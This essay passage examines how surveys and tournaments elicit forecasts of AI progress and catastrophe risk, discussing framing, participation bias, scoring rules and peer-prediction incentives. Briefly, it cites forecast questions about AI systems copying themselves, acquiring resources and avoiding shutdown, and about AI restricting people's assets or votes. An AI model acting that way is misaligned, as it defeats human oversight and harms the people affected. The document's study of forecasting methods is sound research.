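One was that a scenario can be the best match without coming true. Suppose we score progress as 1 for the slow scenario, 2 for the moderate one and 3 for the rapid one. Panelists would then choose "rapid" for anything above 2.5, even if progress fell well short of that scenario's description. They would choose "slow" for anything below 1.5, including a world in which AI had not improved since 2025. Murphy agreed that the report should have included the "best matching" qualification.

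Bouchard also pointed out that the question asked for a share of votes, which is not a probability. Suppose a panelist sees a 10% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, 80% of the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, 15% will choose "rapid" anyway. The average share the panelist should expect is

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%

That is close to the 23% in the report, although this panelist thinks rapid progress is much less likely than that. A panelist with the same beliefs might instead report the most likely share, 15%, or misread the question and answer 10%. An instruction to be realistic could make this problem worse by leading people to give the most likely share when the survey designers wanted the average.

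Murphy at first defended calling the answers probabilities, arguing that asking people to predict the panel's verdict draws on the wisdom of the crowd. It also gives the institute something to score, since nobody can settle objectively whether progress was "rapid". The defence works if everyone will agree about what happened and each panelist reports the average share. Someone who thought an unmistakable event had a 51% chance would then answer 51%, because either the whole panel would vote for it or nobody would. But the defence fails if the panel is likely to be divided. By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, and it made the same correction to the announcement.

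Bouchard's main complaint was that even the slow scenario describes so much progress that reading it could raise all the forecasts. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, replied that there was no sign of this in the answers, because most experts evidently did not find the slow scenario wildly ambitious. Bouchard answered that nobody can detect a framing effect from a single version of a question, just as nobody can judge a drug without a control group. This is correct, and the same limitation applies to the claim that the scenarios did raise the forecasts.

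Bouchard's description of the slow scenario as AGI or nearly AGI now looks too cautious about AI, at least for software. Some panelists thought in 2025 that AI had already reached that scenario. METR published the 3.1-hour result in May 2026, more than four years before the scenario's deadline.

The AGI question that the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel in April and May 2026 was clearer. Panelists gave the probability of a majority verdict instead of predicting a share of votes, though their answers still depended on how they expected the panel to vote.

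### What respondents assume about safeguards

People who agree about how dangerous AI is can give very different estimates if they make different assumptions about what governments and companies will do. Suppose a researcher sees a 60% chance that effective safeguards will be in place when dangerous systems arrive. They put the risk of catastrophe at 4% with those safeguards and 20% without them. The overall risk is

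0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 20% = 10.4%

The researcher's answer should depend on what the question tells them to assume.

| Assumption in the question | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | 10.4% |
| AI development continues unimpeded | 20% |
| Effective safeguards are in place | 4% |

The first two answers differ by about 0.77 in log-odds, with no bias or confusion involved. That is slightly more than the difference between the medians of 5% and 10% in the ESPAI.

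The three ESPAI extinction questions do not mention safeguards. An overall probability should allow for them, but a respondent could easily estimate the risk if AI continues on its present course instead. In its scenarios, LEAP explicitly told panelists to consider what AI will be able to do and to ignore whether regulation or social norms will prevent people from using it. This makes sense for a forecast of capabilities, but a forecast of risk has to include regulation and norms because they could prevent a catastrophe.

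A realism instruction could lead respondents to ignore an assumption about safeguards, as it could with the ESPAI's clause about disruption to science. The researcher in the example would then answer 10.4% whichever assumption the question made. The instruction would therefore appear to correct pessimism in a survey that assumed unimpeded development and optimism in one that assumed effective safeguards.

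### Who answers the ESPAI

Critics also suspect that the ESPAI's estimates are high because people worried about AI are more eager to take part. AI Impacts invited everyone it could contact who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 15% responded, so the respondents could differ considerably from those who didn't respond.

As precautions, AI Impacts described the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 for taking part. About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could have seen only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

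AI Impacts also considered the worst case for missing answers, in which the least worried 5% of participants dropped out before the last extinction question and the least worried 5% of those remaining skipped it. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, where the answer is still 5%.

This calculation covers only people who started the survey, but those who never started could also affect the median. On the HLMI question, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If researchers with such views were about 1.4 times as likely to take part as the others, they would make up only half of all invited researchers. If the difference were any larger, the true median would be below 5%.

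Differences of that size do occur. Women took part at 66% of the overall rate, and authors with more than 1,000 citations at 69%. But not all the known differences inflate the estimates. People who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were about as likely as everyone else to give a probability of at least 5%.

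The best evidence against a large bias is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. These respondents had no obvious reason to take part out of concern about AI. Only 10.3% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest of theirs.

Participation bias could therefore have raised the median somewhat, but it is unlikely to be the only reason the survey found concern. Even if researchers who would give at least 5% on the HLMI question were three times as likely to take part as the others, they would still make up about 31% of everyone invited.

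### Whether asking about extinction suggests it is likely

A survey with no participation bias could still suggest ideas to its respondents. A researcher who has never considered extinction by AI may infer from the question that well-informed people take it seriously, and give it a probability of a few per cent out of politeness. Thomas Dietterich's complaint that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective is partly about this.

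The answers from people who had hardly thought about the subject are good evidence that the 5% median didn't result from worried researchers being more likely to take the survey. They are much weaker evidence that the question's wording didn't affect the median, because people without a settled view are the most likely to be influenced by wording. The public seems to have been influenced this way when the Forecasting Research Institute switched from percentages to odds.

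AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents considered more ordinary dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. This is only a partial answer, because the list of dangers also included a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrong, so these respondents had already read about something close to extinction. Raising other dangers first might also make people more or less worried about extinction.

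There are some signs that respondents did not simply accept what the questions implied. Asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% of 671 respondents answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". However, that question suggests that the concerns are mistaken, which may have encouraged some respondents to agree. AI Impacts also gave half of the respondents an extra example of AI safety research, about reducing bias in AI models, before asking how much priority such research should have. The example made no difference to the answers.

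Neither result shows how mentioning extinction in a survey affects the answers. To test this, a survey could ask some researchers, before mentioning extinction, to describe the worst outcome they think has at least a 1% chance. If few of them described anything like extinction but most gave it a 5% chance when asked directly, much of the concern would come from the question. If many brought it up unprompted, the objection would be much weaker.

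## Whether payment and checking produce more truthful forecasts

Respondents lose nothing by ignoring an instruction to be realistic. Paying them for accuracy, or telling them their forecasts will be checked, gives them a reason to take it seriously. If their forecasts remain too optimistic even when they are paid for accuracy, a one-sentence instruction is unlikely to correct them.

### How a scoring rule rewards honesty

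A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which forecasters expect to earn most by reporting the probability they believe. One can be based on the Brier score, which for a single event is (*q* − *x*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Organisers can pay more for lower scores, as *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) does with a formula that simplifies to 1 − 2(*q* − *x*)².

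Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is *p*. They expect to lose (1 − *q*)² with probability *p*, and *q*² with probability 1 − *p*:

expected loss = *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term on the right comes from uncertainty about the event, and the forecaster can't change it. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only if *q* equals *p*.

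The expected penalty for misreporting a belief is the square of the difference between the reported and believed probabilities, so small misreports are penalized very little. Someone who believes 5% but reports 1% expects to lose (0.01 − 0.05)² = 0.0016 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a perfect forecast earned $100 and the worst possible one earned nothing, that would be 16 cents, which a researcher nervous about sounding alarmist would hardly notice. The researcher would also expect to beat an honest forecaster 95% of the time, because the lower number scores better whenever the event doesn't happen.

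The logarithmic score charges −ln *q* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. Under this rule, misreporting has an expected cost of

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Under the logarithmic score, reporting 1% while believing 5% raises the expected penalty by about 0.041 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. We can't compare that directly with the Brier score's 0.0016, because the logarithmic score has no upper limit. A fairer comparison divides each figure by the increase, under the same rule, from reporting 50% while believing 5%. The result is about 0.8% for the Brier score and about 8% for the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score therefore discourages people more strongly from understating small probabilities, but it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who reports 0% for an event that then happens, so organisers have to cap it.

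### Whether money removes optimism

*Is Optimism Real?* (2012) tested whether sports fans give up hopeful predictions when they are paid more for accuracy. Simmons and Massey asked 770 American football fans to predict the winner of one game and promised a gift certificate of $5 or $50 for a correct answer. About half predicted a game involving their favourite team, and the rest predicted one between two teams they felt neutral about.

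Among fans predicting their own team's game, 81.0% picked their team when the prize was $5 and 75.7% when it was $50. Bookmakers favoured these fans' teams in 54.5% of cases, so an unbiased and well-informed group would have picked them about that often. By that standard, the larger prize removed about a fifth of the bias. However, the difference was not significant, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 13 percentage points, which would be about half of the bias, to a rise of 3.

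The $50 may have been too little to make people honest, so Simmons and Massey looked separately at 313 participants who seemed to believe their predictions. These people said they genuinely expected their chosen team to win, gave it a better than even chance, would be more surprised by a loss than a win, and felt extremely motivated to be accurate. Even they were optimistic. The researchers concluded that most of the optimism was sincere, although a small share of fans probably backed their team without believing in it.

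These were predictions of a winner, and wishes influence that kind of answer most. For *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) instead had 145 Oxford students look at charts of past wheat prices and predict the price at a later date as a number. Some played farmers, who earned more if the price was high, and others played bakers, who earned more if it was low. Both groups could also earn up to £1, £2 or £5, depending on the session, for accuracy under a logarithmic scoring rule.

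Students in the role of farmers predicted prices that were £452 higher, on average, than those predicted by students in the role of bakers, within a possible range of £4,000 to £16,000. Cautious students had a reason to do the opposite, because the accuracy bonus could serve as insurance. A farmer who predicted a low price would earn the bonus when the crop sold badly. The £452 gap excludes 13 students who admitted deliberately skewing some predictions. Including them reduces it to £390.

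The gap did not shrink as the maximum bonus grew. It was £298 with a bonus of £1, £569 with £2 and £645 with £5. The increase may be due to chance (*p* = 0.40), but the results count against one economic theory of wishful thinking, in which people choose pleasant beliefs by weighing the pleasure against the losses from being wrong. The version that Mayraz tested predicts that the gap at £5 should be a fifth of the gap at £1, and the results differed from the predicted pattern (*p* = 0.014).

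Even £5 was a weak incentive because moving a prediction slightly barely reduces the expected payment, as with small lies under the Brier score. If a student's uncertainty about the price had a standard deviation of £1,500, moving the prediction by £226, half of the overall gap, would reduce the expected score by only about 0.011 nats, probably worth a few pence. Mayraz argues that the bias would survive much higher stakes, but the experiment could not test this.

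The gap was larger for the charts that students found hardest to predict (£635) than for the others (£269). Few forecasts are as uncertain as those of the probability of an AI catastrophe, so wishes may influence these forecasts more than they influenced predictions in most laboratory tasks. The gap was also larger among students who were generally confident in their predictions (£628) than among the rest (£276), although this difference was less certain (*p* = 0.07). If the students had just been picking the number they liked because they had no idea, the less confident ones should have been more biased.

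Payment for accuracy seems to help most when extra effort can make the evidence clearer. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,714 people identified patterns, some of which meant a possible electric shock or loss of money. People were worse at recognising the threatening patterns. Higher pay for accuracy reduced this bias only when concentrating harder made the patterns less ambiguous. An AI researcher can look up recent test scores before forecasting next year's, but an extra hour of thought about extinction will probably leave the evidence almost as ambiguous as before.

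Repeated feedback doesn't necessarily remove optimism either. In *Hope Over Experience* (2011), Massey, Simmons and Armor studied football fans' predictions over a season. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Irrational Optimism*, the fans' picks became more accurate with feedback and incentives, but the fans were as biased towards their own team after four months as they had been after four weeks.

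### Expecting to be tested

People may be less optimistic when they know they will soon find out whether they were right. In *Accuracy, Error, and Bias in Predictions for Real Versus Hypothetical Events*, Armor and Sackett (2006) asked 38 students to predict how well they would do in a scavenger hunt, which they all then did. Half knew beforehand that they would have to take part, and the others learned this only after predicting.

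In this experiment and two more, people who did not expect to do the task overestimated their performance, often by a large margin, and their predictions were unrelated to how well they did. Those who expected to do it were less optimistic and very accurate. Armor and Sackett also checked that the predictions tracked individual results, because people who cautiously choose the middle of the scale can look unbiased as a group without knowing anything about their own performance.

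A fourth experiment suggested that people were optimistic about hypothetical tasks because such tasks are uncertain, rather than because they had thought too little about them. If so, getting respondents to think harder would do little to improve a forecast that feels hypothetical.

Knowing that a task is real does not always prevent excessive optimism. The students in the planning experiments by Buehler and colleagues knew they would have to finish their assignments, but their predictions were still too optimistic. Armor and Sackett point out that those predictions did correlate with the results, at 0.36 to 0.81. They also report that some studies which varied whether people expected feedback found no effect on predictions, while others found less optimism.

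An anonymous estimate of extinction risk this century is much more like a prediction about the hypothetical scavenger hunt than one about the real hunt. But the comparison is imperfect, because people can try harder to meet a prediction about their own performance, and an individual researcher can't do that for a prediction about human extinction.

### Honest answers can still be wrong

Payment under a proper scoring rule mainly changes what people are willing to report. Suppose the evidence a researcher has read supports a 10% risk of catastrophe, but wishful thinking has lowered their own estimate to 5%, and they report 2% to avoid looking foolish. A large enough payment would give them a reason to report 5%, but not 10%, because they think 10% would earn them less.

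The *p* in the scoring formula is the probability the person believes, however they arrived at it. Payment corrects a mistaken belief only if it leads the person to find good evidence or to question their own reasoning. In the trial of AI coding tools, the offer of money could not make up for misleading earlier studies.

### Why nobody can collect on extinction

A scoring rule also needs someone to pay. Suppose a forecaster will receive 1 − (*q* − *x*)² in 2100, where *x* is 1 if humanity has died out. In that case there is nobody left to pay or be paid, so the expected payment is

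(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*²)

A scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts of tomorrow's rain would reward forecasters most for setting *q*, their stated probability of extinction, to zero, whatever they believe, because they could collect the payment only if humanity survived.

Paying in advance would avoid that problem. Someone who expects extinction could borrow money now and promise to repay it with extra interest if humanity survives. But for a lender who puts the risk at 5% by 2100, the fair repayment would be only about 5% larger than on an ordinary loan, which adds just 0.07 percentage points to the annual interest rate over the 74 years to 2100. Doubts about whether either side's heirs would honour the agreement would affect the rate far more.

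*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes scoring forecasters both on accuracy and on how well they predict one another's judgements. The organisers can calculate the second score as soon as all the forecasts are in.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

The best-known of these methods is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues designed for questions that nobody can settle (*Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021). The organisers recruit people with good forecasting records and divide them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. If forecasters expect the other group to be careful and well informed, their best guess at its median should be their best guess at the truth.

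Other strategies can also be rewarded. In the paper's example, three forecasters called Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. Each can write zero without thinking, find a figure of 100 million with a quick search, or reach 500 million after serious modelling. If all three write zero, none can gain by switching, and the same is true if all three write 100 million. But if Bob and Charlie know that one member of the group always does the modelling, they can win only by doing it too.

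Karger and colleagues tested the incentive with 1,284 people recruited online, who each forecast the answers to ten questions on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices a few weeks later. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes, and another for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters. The control group entered a lottery for the same prizes. The table shows the median participant's error relative to the control group's average, so lower numbers are better.

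| Measure | Lottery | Scored on outcomes | Reciprocal scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 433 | 423 | 428 |
| Error of central forecasts | −0.34 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Error across the range of forecasts | −0.32 | −0.61 | −0.51 |
| Minutes spent on the survey | 37.1 | 41.5 | 43.8 |

Both incentives made forecasts more accurate than the lottery did. For central forecasts, reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring on outcomes. It did slightly worse when the researchers included people's estimates of the lowest and highest likely values (*p* = 0.03).

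This is good evidence that an incentive can improve forecasts when people can look things up, but weaker evidence for using reciprocal scoring on AI risk. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the participants did not really score one another. They were trying to match a panel of experts, so they had little reason to worry that the other side would be lazy or settle on a convenient number. In a second study, two teams of a dozen forecasters estimated how different policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams' estimates converged, but this does not show that they were right, because nobody could observe the outcomes of policies that governments had not adopted.

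### Whether peer scoring rewards conformity

An obvious objection is that people will report what they expect others to say. Karger and colleagues model a forecaster who cares about the truth to a degree *α* and about the prize to a degree *π*. With the weights written so that they add up to one, this person's best report is

*f* = (*α* × *own estimate* + *π* × *expected average of the others*) / (*α* + *π*)

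In the model, everyone receives independent and unbiased information, and no one has any other reason to expect a particular answer. Each forecaster therefore expects the others' average to equal their own estimate, so the prize gives them no reason to misreport it.

Winning the prize and telling the truth conflict once people know something about their colleagues' opinions. Suppose a researcher believes the risk is 10%, expects the others to average 5%, and cares three times as much about matching them to win the prize as about telling the truth. The researcher's best report is (10% + 3 × 5%)/4 = 6.25%, and a bigger prize would push it closer to 5%.

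Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records are well calibrated, so nobody should expect them to be biased. But a good record on elections and economic growth may not carry over to AI. An XPT participant who rightly expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad would have had to put the chance at 2.3% to earn money for matching the median superforecaster.

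Private information causes a similar problem, since forecasters have no reason to use a fact that the other group doesn't know. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to fix this. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that nobody finds it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. However, the team's median will move only if whoever finds the fact tells the others and persuades many of them. And if the fact is an unpublished result inside an AI company, a team of 50 outsiders may have no chance of finding it. The paper also cites a theoretical result by Waggoner and Chen that rewarding two people for agreeing draws out what is common knowledge between them, which is less than everything they know.

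The objection to reciprocal scoring therefore seems right for AI risk, where researchers disagree widely and often know which opinions are respectable. Some respondents may already take "realistic" to mean "what sensible colleagues would say", and reciprocal scoring would pay them to answer that way. Surveys could instead ask for two numbers, the person's own estimate and their prediction of everyone else's, and pay only for the second. People would then be free to disagree with the group, but they would have no financial reason to be careful or honest about their own estimate.

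### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, uses the same two kinds of answer but doesn't simply reward agreement. Each respondent chooses an answer and predicts what share of the others will choose each option. The score for choosing a particular answer is

ln(*actual share* / *predicted share*)

The predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. A second part of the score rewards people for predicting the shares accurately.

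Suppose a survey asks researchers whether they put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% or more. Respondents predict on average that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. Everyone who said yes scores ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47. If the average prediction for "no" was 75%, everyone who said no scores ln(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22.

The method works because each person's opinion is evidence about what others think. Somebody who privately puts the risk above 5% knows that at least one person holds that view, and should expect it to be a little more common than other people predict. They therefore expect their honest answer to score best. The argument depends on respondents starting from the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, many people taking part, and the others answering honestly.

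If many AI researchers keep high estimates to themselves because they think hardly anyone shares them, this method would suit the problem better than reciprocal scoring, since an unpopular answer can still earn the most. Karger and colleagues cite some evidence that it works in practice, a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues in which it made answers to online surveys more honest. They also describe a related method, choice-matching, in which part of a person's score depends on how well those who chose the same answer predicted everyone's choices. Someone who lies is then scored partly on the predictions of people who see the world differently, and can expect to earn less.

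But a surprisingly common answer can be wrong. If 40% of researchers make the same mistake and everyone expects only 25% to make it, the mistake scores well.

### Tying extinction to questions that close sooner

Organisers can also pay for forecasts of events that will happen, or fail to happen, within a few years. To connect these to extinction, they ask how each outcome would change the person's estimate of the long-term risk. The numbers should satisfy

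P(*catastrophe*) = P(*event*) × P(*catastrophe if event*) + P(*no event*) × P(*catastrophe if no event*)

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a reassuring event by 2030. The event would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and its absence would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by probability, these average to the original 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%). Learning the answer to a question like this is only about 5% to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

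For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds on extinction by AI, and used the answers to write 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much they would learn from a selection of these and from popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions due to close by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (*p* = 0.025). The best new question with that deadline asked about AI systems restricting large numbers of people, for example by freezing their assets or keeping them from voting. It scored 3.55% of the maximum for informativeness, while the best of the popular questions scored 0.28%.

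Payment can make people more careful when they forecast whether the event will happen, but no outcome can show whether they are right about how likely extinction would be if it did. An optimistic forecaster could predict the event correctly and still underestimate the danger that would follow. In 2030, researchers will at least be able to check whether forecasters change their estimates by as much as they said they would.

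### What the XPT paid for

The XPT combined several of these incentives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages over four months. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that participants could earn most of the money by persuading others, forecasting intermediate steps such as a small pandemic, or guessing what other people would predict, rather than by predicting extinction.

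The two groups still ended far apart. The table shows their median estimates for all causes combined by 2100. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although they could earn money by persuading one another. There was no unpaid comparison group, so this doesn't show that payment had no effect. Several participants described practical obstacles in comments on the announcement. One remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time their memory of the details had faded. Another said that the money was one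 reason for carrying on, so payment may have done more to keep people participating than to make them open to other views.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This may be because their views were typical of the group, which is a simpler explanation than that their estimates were more reliable. If people tend to assume that others think as they do, those with typical views will predict the group best. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated how high other people's forecasts would be, as we would expect if they assumed that others shared their views. On the questions that had closed by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate overall, so those results aren't evidence for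 the lower estimates either.

Perhaps none of the incentives made the small probabilities meaningful. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

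### Eight weeks of argument

The institute followed the tournament with a smaller project in April and May 2023, an adversarial collaboration that Jhrosenberg and colleagues describe. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read, debated and looked for questions that could settle their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

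The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. This closed a fifth of the gap in percentage points, but only about 8% of it in log-odds. Some of the movement had nothing to do with the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

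Neither misunderstanding nor different expectations about the next few years explains the remaining gap well. Each side could summarise the other's arguments. The best question found for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Knowing the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points on average. The sceptics said a positive finding would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but in 2023 they gave such a finding only about a 1% chance.

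Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Jhrosenberg and colleagues think this more likely reflects trust in those peers' reasoning than pressure to fit in, but they could not separate the two. This is a problem for any scheme that scores people against their peers, because following a well-informed colleague and conforming to a popular one produce the same forecast.

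The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer timescale. For a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the median forecast was 40% in the worried group and 30% among the sceptics. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Much of the disagreement is about how soon the danger will arrive, so a sceptic who set all hope aside could still give a tiny probability for this century.

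## How workplaces strengthen or weaken optimism in forecasts

The students, sports fans and online volunteers in most of these experiments answered as private individuals. Most AI researchers have an employer, and many have colleagues who may hear their forecasts. An employer can change what researchers believe, for example by showing them results that outsiders have not seen, and it can change what they are willing to report. It can also shift the average forecast of its staff by hiring and keeping people who already hold certain views, even if nobody changes their mind or hides anything.

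Hiring alone can make a view much more common at AI companies than in the field as a whole. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 researchers expect AI to be able to do their jobs by 2030, and the other 700 don't. If half of the believers join AI companies but only a tenth of the doubters do, the companies employ 150 believers and 70 doubters. About 68% of their staff then hold this view, compared with 30% of the field.

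A realism instruction might lead some of these people to discount optimism they picked up at work. It gives them little reason to be more candid if they think a manager could see their answers. It also can't change who was hired. Even if all 220 employees answered as realistically as possible, 68% of them would still be believers.

### Optimism as a way to get work done

Armor, Massey and Sackett (2008) found that people often recommend optimism to others. Their participants read stories about characters who faced events such as heart surgery or an investment in a new business. Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, tested whether this is because people expect optimism to improve performance. In one experiment, 80 people read the same stories and learned each character's true chance of success. Jane, for example, had a 65% chance of succeeding with her investment.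 Participants said what Jane should believe her chance to be, then reconsidered their answer supposing she had important decisions to make or needed motivation to work hard.

In this experiment and a close repeat, participants recommended more optimism to people carrying out a decision than to people still weighing one. In another experiment, participants expected optimism to help more when a person's own actions strongly influenced the outcome.

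Tenney and colleagues then tested whether optimism helps as much as people think. They made some participants more optimistic than others about an upcoming test, for example through feedback on a practice round, and asked other people to predict the results. Optimism made participants persist longer, but it improved their performance less than the predictors expected. A manager who encourages hopeful deadlines may therefore be acting in good faith, and the team may persist longer, but the deadlines would still be poor forecasts.

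But wanting someone to be optimistic is different from wanting them to overestimate their chances. Miller et al. (2021), in *Do People Prescribe Optimism, Overoptimism, or Neither?*, gave 331 students three of the 2008 stories, in versions where the character had little or no control over what happened next. Half said how optimistic or pessimistic the character should be, and the other half said whether the character should overestimate or underestimate the likelihood of success. On a scale from −2 to +2, where 0 meant accuracy, the first group recommended optimism (an average of 0.37) and the second recommended a slight underestimate (−0.23). Two more studies found that students approved of feeling and thinking optimistically but not of overestimating.

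The two sets of experiments conflict less than they appear to. Tenney and colleagues did ask for a percentage, but Jane's effort affected her chances, whereas the characters in the later study could do little except wait. People seem to approve of an inflated number mainly when it might help someone achieve something. This condition fits a forecast of when one's own team will finish training a model much better than it fits an estimate of extinction risk.

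A researcher might keep one date in mind for motivation and a later one for planning, and an instruction to be realistic could prompt them to give the later one. But these experiments tested which beliefs people recommend to others, not whether a workplace that values optimism changes what its staff believe.

Evidence on perceived control is mostly correlational. In a 2002 review, Klein and Helweg-Larsen found that people who felt more control over a risk tended to be more optimistic about it. That optimism could be a bias, but it could also be accurate. Careful drivers, for example, may feel in control because they are at less risk. Similarly, a safety researcher who gives a low estimate of catastrophe may be overrating their own work, or may know that it is going well.

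### Who will see the answer

People also adjust their judgements when they expect to have to justify them. Psychologists call this expectation accountability. It differs from expecting a test because the audience may never learn whether the forecast came true. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People think more carefully and self-critically if they learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, don't know the audience's views, and believe the audience is well informed and cares about both accuracy and how they reached their judgement.

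People tend to agree with their audience when they know its views. In an experiment that Tetlock published in 1983, some participants expected to explain their opinions on controversial political questions to a liberal or a conservative, and their stated opinions moved towards that person's. Participants who didn't know the other person's politics considered more sides of each question. In another of his experiments, people read the evidence in a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. They gave too much weight to the evidence they read first if they learned only after reading it all that they would have to justify their verdict, but not if they knew from the start.

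Both results are discouraging for AI surveys. Many researchers formed their opinions about AI risk years ago, so asking them to justify those opinions now comes late. Most also know roughly what their colleagues and managers think, so accountability at work could just make their answers more alike.

Anonymity frees respondents from the pressure to agree, but gives them one less reason to think hard. The respondent who was uneasy about giving 65% gave that figure in a survey that seemed anonymous, but drifted towards lower numbers in conversation. This is one person's testimony, but it is what we would expect if anonymity helps.

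Comparisons between surveys are less clear. In May 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. The 44 who replied gave a median chance of 30% that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. That was higher than most of the estimates that individuals had published under their own names, as we would expect if people give lower estimates in public. However, three other anonymous surveys on similar questions gave lower averages. The most similar one asked about existential catastrophe from AI, whatever the cause. One of its organisers thought this should have produced higher answers, but the median was 10%.

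The organiser pointed out that respondents might have known his high estimate and leaned towards it. If so, they could have been responding to a known audience even though their answers were anonymous.

Answers to the same question also varied widely between employers. The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI gave an average of 80%, while those who named OpenAI gave about 21%. These averages are rough because so few people were included and many others did not name an employer. The difference between employers is also only a correlation. People who already thought the danger was extreme may have chosen to work at MIRI, or people may have formed that view while working there, and telling respondents to be realistic would not show which explanation is right.

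### Engineers and managers at NASA

People in the same workplace can give very different estimates of the same danger, and the space shuttle program is a well-known example. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger disaster. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, with the lowest coming from managers.

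The two ends of that range differ by about 6.9 in log-odds, roughly eight times the difference between the two formats of the ESPAI's HLMI question. Feynman noted that with a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle on each launch, NASA could have launched one every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The shuttle estimates can now be compared with a record, unlike estimates of AI catastrophe. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, Challenger and Columbia. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. NASA changed the shuttle after 1986, so the risk was not constant, but no plausible adjustment for this would make the managers' figure fit the record.

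Feynman considered two explanations for the managers' figure. They might have wanted to assure the government of success to keep their funding, or they might have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so poorly with their engineers. Feynman could not establish whether the problem lay in what the managers reported or in what they believed.

The meaning of the number was also unclear. A safety officer responsible for protecting the public from failed launches had found that about 1 in 25 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights had failed. He thought special care might reduce the failure rate of the shuttle's rockets to 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

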